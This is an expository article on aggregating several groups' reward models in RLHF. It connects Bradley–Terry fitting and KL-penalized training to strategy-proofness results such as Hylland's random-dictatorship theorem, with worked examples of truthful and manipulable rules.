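# Cardinal reward models and the manipulability of utility aggregation

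## Reward models, lotteries and truthful reporting

A reward model is a function that assigns each response to a prompt a number that rates how good the response is. Developers usually train the reward model on human feedback, then train a language model to write responses that get high numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces this method (RLHF) partly to ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control.

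People disagree about what a good response is, so a developer who serves several groups with one model needs a way to combine what they want. One way is to obtain a separate reward model for each group and train on the sum. Reward models are cardinal, which means that the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Adding them therefore takes account of intensity, or how much better one response is than another for a person. But the groups supply the numbers, and a group that misreports its rewards may end up with a model it likes better. Economists worked on this problem long before language models existed, and their main results are discouraging. One of these is Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem about rules that turn reported utilities into probabilities.

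### From comparisons to a reward model

A labeler is a person who compares or rates responses for use in training. In the usual arrangement the labeler sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To get from picks to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers response x to response y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

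Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Two responses with equal rewards split the picks evenly, a gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of them, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) that Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, that Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, and that statisticians have long used it to rank players in sports.

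The developer then looks for the function r that makes the recorded picks most probable. In practice this means minimizing the negative log-likelihood

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with one term for each comparison. If r places the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss; if r places it 2 points below, the comparison adds 2.13. When 73 of 100 labelers prefer x to y, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of about 1. The function itself is normally a neural network that takes in the prompt and the response together, so it can also score responses to prompts that no labeler has seen.

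Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, and the data cannot determine where zero lies. The model also requires preferences to be consistent across pairs. If A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%, then A must beat C in about 84%. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores fits a population whose preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also note that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with only n − 1 free parameters. These properties do not settle whether the fitted gaps measure the intensity of preferences.

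### Training on the reward

Suppose the starting model gives response x the probability q(x). The developer wants a new distribution p with a higher expected reward. If reward were the only goal, p would put everything on the single top-scoring response, even one that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost with strength λ for moving the trained model's distribution away from the starting model's. Training then maximizes

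Σ p(x)·r(x) − λ·KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)).

The quantity KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The problem has an exact solution:

p(x) ∝ q(x)·exp(r(x)/λ).

To prove this, let p* be the distribution on the right, and let Z be the sum of q(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of p* add up to 1. The objective can then be written as λ·log Z − λ·KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never above zero and equals zero only when p equals p*.

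So the trained model reweights the starting model's probabilities toward responses with higher reward. A large λ keeps the model near its starting point, while a λ close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward response. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but rescaling the rewards does change the result, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

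Real training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps and only approximates this solution. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set this gap aside by assuming that the network can express any distribution, and they treat each prompt separately. They replace r with the sum of the groups' reward functions, each multiplied by the group's size. Their analysis allows a family of penalties, including KL.

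### Lotteries and expected utility

A distribution over responses is a lottery, which is decision theorists' term for a probability distribution over outcomes. Describing what a group wants from a trained model therefore requires describing how the group ranks lotteries. The standard approach ranks them by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

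The utilities come from choices between lotteries, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) attributes to Ramsey and later to von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person likes A best, then B, then C, we can set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0. We then offer a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability t and C otherwise, and vary t until the person is indifferent. If that happens at t = 0.6, the utility of B is 0.6. A person who finds B nearly as good as A will be indifferent only at a much higher t. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. These require that the person can compare any two lotteries, that the preferences contain no cycles, that any outcome, however bad, can be worth risking if its probability is small enough,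 and that a part shared by two lotteries doesn't affect the choice between them.

The two end points, 1 and 0, were arbitrary. With 5 for A and 2 for C, the same answers would give B a utility of 3.8, and every choice between lotteries would stay the same. A person's preferences thus determine a utility function only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, these utilities do not by themselves allow comparisons between people. Two people can give identical answers to every question about lotteries even if one would be delighted with A and the other finds it only the least bad option. Anyone who adds up the utilities of two groups therefore needs another source for a common unit.

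Real people don't always satisfy the axioms. Maurice Allais devised a counterexample in the early 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function produces both choices. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a single reward number, but that essentially none of the conditions hold for labelers, because their preferences drift during labeling and depend on how the question is put. These are good reasons to doubt that a learned reward accurately represents a person's preferences. They are weaker reasons to reject taking expectations, because a hospital that draws thousands of responses from a model gets something close to the average reward, however its staff would feel about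 a single gamble.

### Two groups and three responses

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting model gives each probability 1/3. A might be a terse answer, C an exhaustive one and B something in between. Group 1 likes A best, group 2 likes C best, and both put B a little above the middle. The penalty strength λ is 0.25, and both groups report their true rewards.

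| Response | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Sum | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.237 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.527 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.237 |

The last column comes from the solution above. Dividing the sums by 0.25 gives 4, 4.8 and 4. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 121.5 and 54.6, and dividing each by the total of 230.7 gives the probabilities. Each group's expected reward is 0.237 + 0.6 × 0.527, or about 0.553. The starting model would have given each group 0.533, so training on honest reports slightly raises the expected reward of both.

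The example assumes, as Sun and colleagues do, that groups care about expected reward and not about the penalty. This is natural when the penalty serves the provider, who wants to keep the model close to something known to work, but less so if the groups themselves value the starting model's fluency. Under this assumption, training on truthful reports does not give the groups the highest expected reward they could jointly get. A model that always answered B would give each of them 0.6, but the penalty keeps the probability of B at 0.527.

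The groups also have a lot at stake in whose rewards the provider uses. If the provider had trained on group 1's rewards alone, with the same λ, group 1 would have an expected reward of about 0.919 and group 2 about 0.114.

The training rule's result also depends on the unit of reward, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory. If both groups expressed their rewards on a scale from 0 to 2, their preferences over lotteries would not change, but the probability of B would rise from 0.527 to 0.712.

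### Who could misreport

Sun and colleagues describe a potential market in which a provider fine-tunes one model for several customers, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city with different specialties. Each customer submits a reward model and a head count, and the provider cannot check either. The reward model can be any function the rules allow.

Paid labelers have less room to misreport because they only pick between pairs of responses, but they can still choose as if they held different views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worry about labelers who do this systematically to promote narratives they favor. The crowd workers in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) misreport when it brings them more influence or more pay. Labelers can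 also produce bad data without lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention as a source alongside strategy and ideology, and adds that the platform's contracting determines who does the labeling.

Users also rate responses during ordinary use. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat training on preferences as a form of implicit voting, and they count users, annotators and the testers who probe models for faults among those with an incentive to steer the result. One user's ratings hardly matter among millions, but a coordinated campaign might change the outcome.

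### Strategy-proofness

A rule, in the sense that matters here, takes a report from every participant and returns a lottery. It is strategy-proof if nobody can ever raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the rule, u the true utility function of some participant, v any other function that the participant might report, and R the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategy-proof if

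E[u | f(u, R)] ≥ E[u | f(v, R)]

for every participant and every choice of u, v and R. Both sides use the true utility u, because a lie changes the lottery and leaves the liar's tastes alone. The standard is a strict one: a single situation in which a single lie pays is enough to fail it. In return, participants under a strategy-proof rule need not guess what the others will do. Economists also call the property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

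Comparisons need a slightly different version of the definition, because even an honest labeler's answers are partly random under the Bradley–Terry model. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a labeler truthful if the labeler draws answers from that model using the true reward function, and strategic if the labeler uses a different one. They then compare the labeler's average utility over the draws. They chose this over a definition based on individual answers because a labeler who reverses an answer afterwards may only be correcting a mistake. They also define a weaker property, ε-strategyproofness, under which lying can raise the labeler's utility by at most ε. Other definitions depart further from the original. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, telling the truth has to benefit the labeler only over the labeling job as a whole, and the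 benefit is influence or money instead of the trained model's behavior.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the classic result on strategy-proof voting rules that do not use chance. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favorite among the possible winners always wins. Allan Gibbard published the result in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

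A language model that samples its responses falls outside this theorem, because chance picks the response. Treating each lottery as a candidate does not make the theorem apply, because it requires that voters be able to rank the candidates in any order, and people who maximize expected utility cannot rank lotteries in any order. For example, someone who prefers A to C must also prefer a 60% chance of A, with C otherwise, to a 50% chance of A, with C otherwise. Restrictions of this kind sometimes allow strategy-proof rules that are not dictatorships. Hylland's theorem determines the extent to which they do when voters report utilities and the outcome is a lottery.

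## Hylland's theorem

### Rules that take rankings

Hylland's theorem extends an earlier result about voting rules in which voters only rank the outcomes. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which of these rules are strategy-proof when they may use chance. Because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one outcome to another, strategy-proofness requires that an honest ranking give the voter at least as much expected utility as any other ranking, for every utility function that fits the voter's true order.

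Some rules are strategy-proof. One draws a ballot at random and chooses its top outcome. Another draws two outcomes at random and decides between them by majority vote. Voters can't gain by lying about the pair, because a lie can only swing the decision toward the outcome they like less. Tossing a coin to choose between these two rules is also strategy-proof.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule for rankings is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A rule is unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the lottery, and duple if the chosen outcome always comes from the same pair. A unilateral rule doesn't have to choose its voter's favorite. *Recent Results on Strategy-Proofness of Random Social Choice Functions* (Roy, Sadhukhan and Sen, 2021) gives the example of a rule that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to one person's first, second and third choices.

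Many of these mixtures can fail to choose an outcome that everyone likes best. With three outcomes, for example, a randomly drawn pair leaves out everyone's favorite a third of the time. To prevent this, suppose we require that an outcome get probability 0 whenever everyone prefers the same other outcome to it. With three or more outcomes, the mixture then cannot contain a duple rule, because the voters might all prefer a third outcome to both members of the pair. Any unilateral rule in the mixture must always pick its voter's favorite, so the mixture is a random dictatorship.

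### Rules that take utilities

Unlike a rule that takes only rankings, a rule that takes utilities could give a compromise a good chance of being chosen when everyone values it at 0.9 and no chance when everyone values it at 0.1. It also has to meet a weaker requirement, since an honest report must be optimal only for the one utility function it describes.

The mathematics is also harder with utilities than with rankings. When a voter swaps two neighboring outcomes in a ranking, a strategy-proof rule can change only the probabilities of those two. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) point out in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* that when voters report utilities, changing a single number could in principle shift every probability.

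In 1980, Hylland nevertheless reached the same answer as Gibbard, in an unpublished part of his doctoral dissertation. Hylland (2010), *Articles and Notes by Aanund Hylland in Norwegian and English*, summarizes two results. A strategy-proof rule is a random dictatorship if it never selects an outcome when everyone prefers another, and it is an outright dictatorship if it never selects a lottery when everyone prefers another lottery.

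Dutta and colleagues state the theorem with unanimity, which is a weaker condition than either of Hylland's. There are at least three outcomes and finitely many voters. Each voter has a single favorite, with utility 1, and the worst outcome has utility 0. Any utility function of this kind is possible. Then a rule is strategy-proof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship, meaning that there are fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

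probability of x = the sum of wᵢ over all voters i whose favorite is x.

One direction of the theorem, that random dictatorship is strategyproof, is easy to prove. What a voter writes on their ballot doesn't affect the chance that it is drawn, and if it is drawn, the voter does best by having named their true favorite. The other direction is that no other rule meets the theorem's conditions.

The theorem requires at least three outcomes. With only two, a scaled utility function must assign 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other, so voters cannot report how strongly they prefer one, and majority voting is strategy-proof.

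In the example of two groups and three responses, a random dictatorship with equal weights produces A and C with probability one half each and never produces B. Each group's expected reward is then 0.5, which is lower than the 0.553 it gets from honest training and even the 0.533 it gets from the untrained model.

### Why no other rule works

The proof by Dutta and colleagues begins with two voters and relies on people who are almost indifferent between their two best outcomes. Suppose voter 1 likes A best. Voter 2 likes C best, values A at 1 − η, where η is small, and values everything else at one half or less. If voter 2 claimed to like A best, unanimity would force the rule to choose A for certain, and this would be worth 1 − η to voter 2. Honesty must do at least as well, so

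p(C) + (1 − η)·p(A) + ½·p(others) ≥ 1 − η.

The left side is at most 1 − ½·p(others), so p(others) ≤ 2η. As η approaches 0, the combined probability of A and C approaches 1.

Let w be the share that A gets in this limit. Then w can't depend on how voter 1 values the outcomes below A. If one report with A on top gave A a larger share than another, voter 1 would always use it, since anyone who prefers A to C gains when probability moves from C to A.

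The proof then reverses the roles, so that voter 1 is almost indifferent between A and C. A again gets a limiting share, w′, which must equal w for the proof to work. If w′ were larger than w, a voter 1 who cared only about A and faced an almost indifferent voter 2 could gain by pretending to be almost indifferent too. So w′ is at most w.

The 2007 paper swapped the order of two limits without justification, as John Hegeman of Stanford noticed. In an erratum, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, proved one inequality by the argument just given, but proved the opposite inequality only with an added assumption. It is enough to assume that an outcome gets probability 0 if everyone likes it least. The theorem still holds, because Hylland had proved it by a different route, and Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*,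 published a separate proof from strategy-proofness and unanimity. The remaining steps assume w′ = w.

The same w must apply to every pair of favorites. Suppose voter 1 likes B best, with A barely behind and everything else near 0, while voter 2 likes C best, with B barely behind. If voter 1 is honest, B is chosen with a probability close to the weight for the pair B and C. If voter 1 instead claims to like A best, with C a close second, A is chosen with a probability equal to the weight for A and C. Voter 1 values A almost as much as B, so the weight for B and C must be at least as large as the weight for A and C. Exchanging A and B in the argument shows that the two weights are equal, and similar comparisons cover the remaining pairs.

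It remains to show that an outcome nobody ranks first gets nothing. This takes a preliminary fact: if a voter raises the reported utility of B and leaves the other utilities alone, the probability of B cannot fall. Let u be the old utility function and v the new one, and let p and p′ be the lotteries that they produce. A voter with utilities u must not gain by reporting v, and a voter with utilities v must not gain by reporting u. Adding these two inequalities gives

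(v(B) − u(B))·(p′(B) − p(B)) ≥ 0.

The first factor is positive, so the second cannot be negative.

Now suppose there are three outcomes, voter 1 likes A best, voter 2 likes C best, and B still has a positive probability. Raise B's utility toward 1 for both voters. B keeps a positive probability, so the limiting probabilities are some a, b and c with b above 0. Next, replace voter 1 with someone who likes B best, values A almost as much and values C at 0. By the earlier steps, honesty gives this person B with probability w and C otherwise, an expected utility of w. Pretending to like A best, with B just behind, would bring back the lottery a, b, c, which is worth about a + b. So w ≥ a + b. A mirror-image replacement for voter 2 shows that 1 − w ≥ b + c. Adding the two gives

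1 ≥ a + 2b + c = 1 + b,

which contradicts b > 0. Additional outcomes only add terms to the right-hand side.

All the probability therefore goes to the two favorites. Voter 1 can secure a share of w for A by pretending to be nearly indifferent, and voter 2 can secure 1 − w for C in the same way. Honest reports must give each favorite at least that share, so the shares are exactly w and 1 − w.

The proof for n voters uses induction. If voters 1 and 2 always submit identical reports, an n-voter rule becomes a rule for n − 1 voters that is still unanimous and strategy-proof. By the induction hypothesis, this rule is a random dictatorship in which the merged pair has some weight β. If β is 0, the pair has no influence even when their reports differ. If β is positive, subtracting the other voters' shares and dividing by β leaves a two-voter rule. The first part of the proof applies to this rule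 and shows that it splits β between voters 1 and 2 in fixed proportions. The other voters' reports can't alter the split. If they could, a voter 3 who shared voter 1's favorite and liked voter 2's favorite least would report whatever gave voter 1 the larger share.

The argument shows why intensity of preference is so hard to use. If a rule favors a compromise because people value it highly, it also gives them a reason to claim that they value it highly, or that it's their favorite. When a person's top two outcomes can be arbitrarily close in utility, they lose almost nothing by lying in these ways.

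### The price of a random dictatorship

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the loss of utility with 1,000 voters and 1,001 outcomes. Each voter has a different favorite, and all rank the remaining outcome second. A random dictatorship can never choose that outcome. If each voter values their own favorite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at 0, choosing the second choice would give each voter 0.99, whereas a random dictatorship with equal weights gives each an expected utility of 0.001.

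The same problem explains the stronger result, which allows only outright dictatorship and which Gibbard had already proved for rankings. Whenever two or more voters have positive weight, some utilities make everyone prefer a compromise to the random draw, just as both groups in the example prefer B for certain, at 0.6, to an even chance of A or C. If a single voter has all the weight, no such compromise exists, because any change would hurt that voter.

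### Raw scale does not help

In the theorem, every report is on a scale from 0 to 1, but a provider who collects reward models receives raw numbers. It might seem that a rule could do better by using the raw scale as information about intensity, giving more influence to a group whose rewards range from 0 to 10.

Let u be a utility function and let v = 2u. Both express the same preferences over lotteries. Strategy-proofness requires that a voter with utilities u not gain by reporting v, and that a voter with utilities v not gain by reporting u:

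E[u | f(u, R)] ≥ E[u | f(v, R)] and E[v | f(v, R)] ≥ E[v | f(u, R)].

Dividing the second inequality by 2 gives the reverse of the first, so both reports must give the voter the same expected utility. The same holds for any other positive multiple. A rule is therefore not strategy-proof if a voter can change their own expected utility by inflating their reported utilities.

In principle, a voter's raw scale could still affect the other voters. To rule this out, suppose we fix one raw version of each scaled utility function and let voters submit only these. Hylland's theorem applies to the restricted rule, which must be a random dictatorship if it is unanimous. If we then change the raw version of a single function, the theorem applies again. The weights must stay the same, because the rule treats all the other reports as before and those reports already determine the weights. The raw scale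 therefore has no effect on any voter.

### Coarse utilities and clear favorites

The proof relies on near-ties at the top, and Dutta and colleagues show that excluding near-ties makes room for other rules, but only a little. They assume that any two different utilities differ by at least η. An earlier version, *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005), has utilities rise in equal steps of η. With three outcomes, the step sizes it allows include 1/4.

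Their example has two voters and three outcomes. If both voters have the same favorite, the rule chooses it. If the favorites differ, each favorite gets a probability of one half, unless the remaining outcome is second for both voters and both value it at one half or more. In that case, the remaining outcome gets a probability of 2d, taken equally from the two favorites. A voter who values it at u gains d·(2u − 1) from this change, so the rule makes the change only when it hurts neither voter.

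The lie that limits d is a false claim about one's favorite. Suppose voter 1 likes B best, values A at 1 − η and values C at 0. Voter 2 likes C best, B second and A least, and values B at one half or more. Both prefer B to A, so A gets nothing. B and C get one half each, which is worth 0.5 to voter 1. If voter 1 claims to like A best and B second, B looks like a shared compromise. The rule then gives A and C a probability of 0.5 − d each and gives B 2d, so voter 1 gets

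(0.5 − d)·(1 − η) + 2d.

This is at most 0.5 exactly when d ≤ η/(2(1 + η)). At η = 1/4, the limit on d is 0.1, and the compromise has a probability of at most 0.2. At η = 0.01, its probability is less than 0.01. For the two groups in the running example, with η = 1/4, the largest permitted d raises each group's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.52.

Dutta and colleagues also prove a general version of this decline. For any sequence of strategy-proof, unanimous rules with smaller and smaller η, wherever the rules' lotteries converge, they converge to the lottery of one fixed random dictatorship. They add that with four or more outcomes, the set of usable rules appears to be small even before the limit.

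A provider cannot use this exception just by asking for ratings on a coarse scale, because the utilities themselves have to be coarse. If voter 1 in the last example values A at 0.99 but the form offers only steps of 1/4, then with d = 0.1 the lie now yields 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.2 = 0.596, while honesty yields 0.5.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, returns to rules for rankings but requires honesty to be optimal only for voters whose utilities lie in a chosen set. One of Lederer's rules chooses an outcome for certain if all but at most k of the n voters rank it first, and otherwise chooses the top outcome on a randomly drawn ballot. Suppose there are ten voters and k = 1. Eight rank X first, one ranks Z first, and the last gets utility 1 from Y, u from X and 0 from Z, with u between 0 and 1. An honest ballot gives the last voter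 an expected utility of 0.1 + 0.8u. Ranking X first instead makes X certain and gives u, so honesty is at least as good only if u is at most one half.

In general, this rule is truthful exactly for voters whose gap between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second choice and last, which means their second choice is worth at most 1/(k + 1) on the 0 to 1 scale. Another of Lederer's rules chooses any outcome that a majority ranks first, and otherwise picks at random, with equal probability, from all outcomes that somebody ranks first. With three outcomes and any number of voters, it is truthful if nobody values their second choice above one half. Lederer shows that both rules are close to the best possible among rules that depend only on how many voters put each outcome at each rank.

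These rules reduce the role of chance when most voters agree, but they give probability only to outcomes that somebody ranks first, so they don't help a shared second choice. Their advantage also disappears when favorites are not clear. Suppose the set includes voters whose utility gap between first and second choice is at most ε/2 times their gap between second and third. Then a truthful rule that never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers another cannot guarantee a probability above ℓ/n + ε to an outcome that ℓ of the n voters rank first. With ε = 0.01, the favorite of 90 voters in 100 is guaranteed at most 0.91, compared with 0.90 under a random draw of ballots.

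Near-ties are hard to avoid for a language model, because two responses that differ by a comma are worth almost the same to nearly everyone. A minimum gap is therefore plausible only if the provider first narrows the choice to a short list of clearly different responses.

### Ties at the top

Dutta and colleagues' version of the theorem assumes that no voter has an exact tie for first place. Hylland and Nandeibam allow such ties and reach a slightly weaker conclusion. Each voter still has a fixed weight, but if a voter has several favorites, that weight can be divided among them in any proportions. Economists call this a weak random dictatorship.

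When a dictator has several equally good favorites, other people's preferences can affect the outcome. Gibbard describes a serial dictatorship, in which a dictator picks first and a "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's tied favorites. Neither can gain by lying. But if the rule instead broke the dictator's ties in favor of whatever the henchman ranked lower, the henchman would gain by reporting the reverse order. The strategy-proof rules are therefore only some of the weak random dictatorships, and none of them gives any probability to an outcome that is everyone's second choice.

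### The premises in a training pipeline

A trained language model meets two of the theorem's premises, since it produces lotteries and even one prompt has far more than three possible responses. The theorem also assumes that participants cannot pay for influence, so it does not cover a provider who charges groups according to their reports.

**Any utility function is possible.** This assumption holds, or nearly holds, when a group may submit any reward model it likes. It fails when every reward must be a linear function of a few fixed features. Suppose length is the only feature and the three responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Each group then prefers either the longest or the shortest response, and the utility of the middle one is always halfway between the other two. A majority vote between longer and shorter is unanimous and strategy-proof, but it is not a random dictatorship. Adding features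 allows more kinds of preference, but with n responses and fewer than n − 1 features, some utility functions remain impossible, and the proof may need them.

Training on many prompts also restricts preferences if each group adds up its rewards across prompts. A provider could let a hospital's cardiologists decide the answers to cardiology prompts and its surgeons the answers to surgical ones. Neither group could gain by lying, and if both had the same favorite answer to every prompt, the model would give those answers. However, the model as a whole may not be either group's favorite. This division of authority is useful when groups have separate specialties, but it does not produce a compromise on prompts where they disagree.

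A KL penalty breaks the unanimity premise, because the trained model keeps some probability on every response that the starting model could give. Suppose both groups in the example submit group 1's rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. Training on the sum with λ = 0.25 gives A, both groups' favorite, a probability of 0.961. If both instead report 0.95 for B, A's probability falls to 0.599. No positive λ prevents this for all reports, since B's reward can always be closer to A's.

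The failure is milder when measured by reward. With B at 0.95, each group still has an expected reward of 0.98 out of a possible 1. In general, the trained model's expected summed reward falls short of the best response's by at most λ·log(1/q), where q is the starting model's probability of that response. The bound holds because the trained model maximizes reward minus penalty, and a model that always gave the best response would incur a penalty of exactly λ·log(1/q). The bound is 0.275 in the example. It can be much larger for a long response, which may have a very small starting probability.

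Without unanimity the theorem no longer applies, and many more rules are truthful. Van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà describe a large class of them in *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*. Training on the sum of the rewards is not truthful, even with a single group. If the provider trains on group 1's rewards alone, honest reporting gives the group an expected reward of 0.919, and doubling every reported number raises this to 0.984. By the argument about raw scale, no strategy-proof rule could respond this way. The penalty therefore removes the theorem's unanimity premise and also gives even a dictator a reason to inflate its reported rewards.

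**Participants report utilities.** A group that submits a finished reward model is reporting a utility function, as the theorem requires. Paid labelers submit only comparisons, but that alone does not avoid the result. Suppose that for every utility function a labeler might have, there were a way of answering the questions that was best regardless of what the other labelers did. A program could then take each labeler's utility function and give those answers. The program and the training procedure together would be a strategy-proof rule for utilities, and if that rule were unanimous, it would have to be a random dictatorship. Random noise in the answers does not change this, because averaging over the noise still yields a lottery.

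A provider who accepts arbitrary reward functions, charges nothing and always follows unanimous agreement can therefore ensure that no group benefits from lying only by drawing a group at random and giving its favorite response. To give a shared second choice some probability, the provider has to give up one of those three features or accept that groups can sometimes benefit from lying. The theorem does not show how large the gains from lying are, how often they arise or how much a liar must know about the other reports.

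## Rules that use intensity and stay truthful

### Fixed menus

Hylland's theorem doesn't apply if a provider gives up unanimity, and the provider can then build truthful rules that respond to how much people like a compromise. The simplest kind starts with a fixed menu of lotteries. One participant reports a utility function, and the rule picks the lottery on the menu with the highest expected utility under that function. The report can't change the menu, and an honest report gets the participant the best lottery on it, so the participant can't gain by lying.

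Every truthful rule for a single participant is equivalent to offering a menu of lotteries and giving the participant the best one. The menu is the set of all lotteries the rule can produce. The participant could get any of them by sending the right report, so an honest report must already yield the best one. With several participants, the same is true of each of them when the others' reports are fixed. A participant's menu may depend on the others' reports but not on the participant's own.

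This also explains why unanimity is restrictive. With one participant, unanimity requires the menu to include getting each outcome for certain. That participant would then pick their favorite, and their utilities for the other outcomes would have no effect. A rule that uses those utilities has to prevent the participant from getting their favorite for certain.

Van der Stel and colleagues build their truthful rules from unilateral and duple rules, as Gibbard did, but with lotteries in place of outcomes. In a unilateral rule, one fixed participant chooses from a fixed set of lotteries. In a duple rule, the weight on each of two fixed lotteries depends on which participants prefer it. A choice between two lotteries can depend on intensity, unlike a choice between two outcomes.

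For the same two groups and three responses, one lottery could be B for certain and the other an even chance of A or C. The rule chooses B if both groups prefer it to the even chance, and the even chance otherwise. A group supports B if it values B at 0.6 but not if it values B at 0.4, and neither group can gain by supporting the lottery it likes less. In the example each group gets 0.6, which is more than the 0.553 from honest training on the sum. But if both groups had group 1's rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the rule would still choose B even though both like A best, because B is better than an even chance of A or C.

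### The quadratic lottery

Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Responsive Lotteries*, looked for menus that make honesty strictly better than any lie. Their quadratic lottery does this for three outcomes. Suppose a participant's favorite has utility 1, the worst outcome 0 and the middle one a. The participant reports α as the utility of the middle outcome, and the rule uses these probabilities:

- favorite: (4 − α²)/6
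- middle: (1 + 2α)/6
- worst: (1 − α)²/6

They add up to 1. The participant's expected utility is

(4 − α²)/6 + a·(1 + 2α)/6,

and its derivative with respect to α is (a − α)/3. This is positive when α is below a and negative when α is above it, so the best report is α = a. The expected utility also equals (4 + a + a²)/6 − (α − a)²/6, which means that an error costs the same in either direction. If a is 0.5, a report of 0 yields 0.75, the honest report yields 0.79, and a report of 1 yields 0.75 again.

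The rule works because, as the report rises, the participant gives up more probability of their favorite for each unit added to the middle outcome. A small increase in α moves some probability to the middle outcome, taking a fraction α of it from the favorite and the rest from the worst outcome. The participant gains a and loses α on each unit moved, so raising the report helps only until α reaches a.

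We can also build the quadratic lottery from the questions that decision theorists use to measure utility. The provider draws a number t at random between 0 and 1. It then carries out whichever is better according to α: the middle outcome for certain, or a lottery that yields the favorite with probability t and the worst outcome otherwise. If the provider follows this procedure with probability 1/3, gives the reported favorite with probability 1/2 and gives the middle outcome with probability 1/6, the total probabilities match those above.

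The last two parts prevent lies about the order by making each outcome at least as likely as any that the participant ranks below it. A false ranking then only moves probability toward worse outcomes. Without these parts, a participant could call their favorite the middle outcome, report α = 1 and get it for certain.

Feige and Tennenholtz wanted to learn people's utilities from a single lottery rather than a long series of questions. People have little reason to answer a long series carefully if their answers have no consequences. If every choice takes effect, earlier outcomes may change how much people value later ones.

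Collecting this information means that participants often don't get what they want. The quadratic lottery gives a favorite a probability of at most 2/3. Feige and Tennenholtz extend it to n outcomes, where no outcome gets a probability above 2/n, which is 0.2% for a list of 1,000 responses. They suggest that about four alternatives is a good number in practice. A provider could also choose the reported favorite with probability q and use the lottery otherwise. This remains truthful but weakens the incentive to report accurately. With q at 0.99, a participant whose true a is 0.5 loses only about 0.0004 by reporting 0 or 1.

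### A hard limit on KL divergence

A small change to training produces a fixed menu. The provider replaces the KL penalty with a limit K, set in advance, so the menu is all distributions p with KL(p‖q) ≤ K. Training then maximizes the expected reported reward over this menu. If only one group reports, it can't do better than to submit its true rewards.

The solution still has the form p(x) ∝ q(x)·exp(r(x)/λ), but λ is now whatever number makes the divergence equal to K. If the group doubles its rewards, λ doubles as well and the trained model stays the same, so the group gains nothing by inflating them.

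When the provider trained on group 1's rewards alone with a KL penalty, doubling those rewards raised the group's expected reward from 0.919 to 0.984, because the doubling increased the KL divergence from 0.575 to 0.930. With a hard limit of 0.575 on the divergence, the group gets 0.919 whether or not it doubles its rewards.

The group also doesn't gain by changing the relative sizes of the rewards it reports. If it reports 0 for B instead of 0.6, the model gives A a probability of 0.851 and B 0.074, and the group's true expected reward falls to 0.896.

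An honest report is the only best one here, apart from changes of scale and zero point. This is because log(p(x)/q(x)) equals r(x)/λ plus a constant, so groups with different preferences over lotteries get different models. This holds as long as K is too small for the model to always give a favorite response. In the example, once K reaches log 3, or about 1.10, the model always gives the group's favorite.

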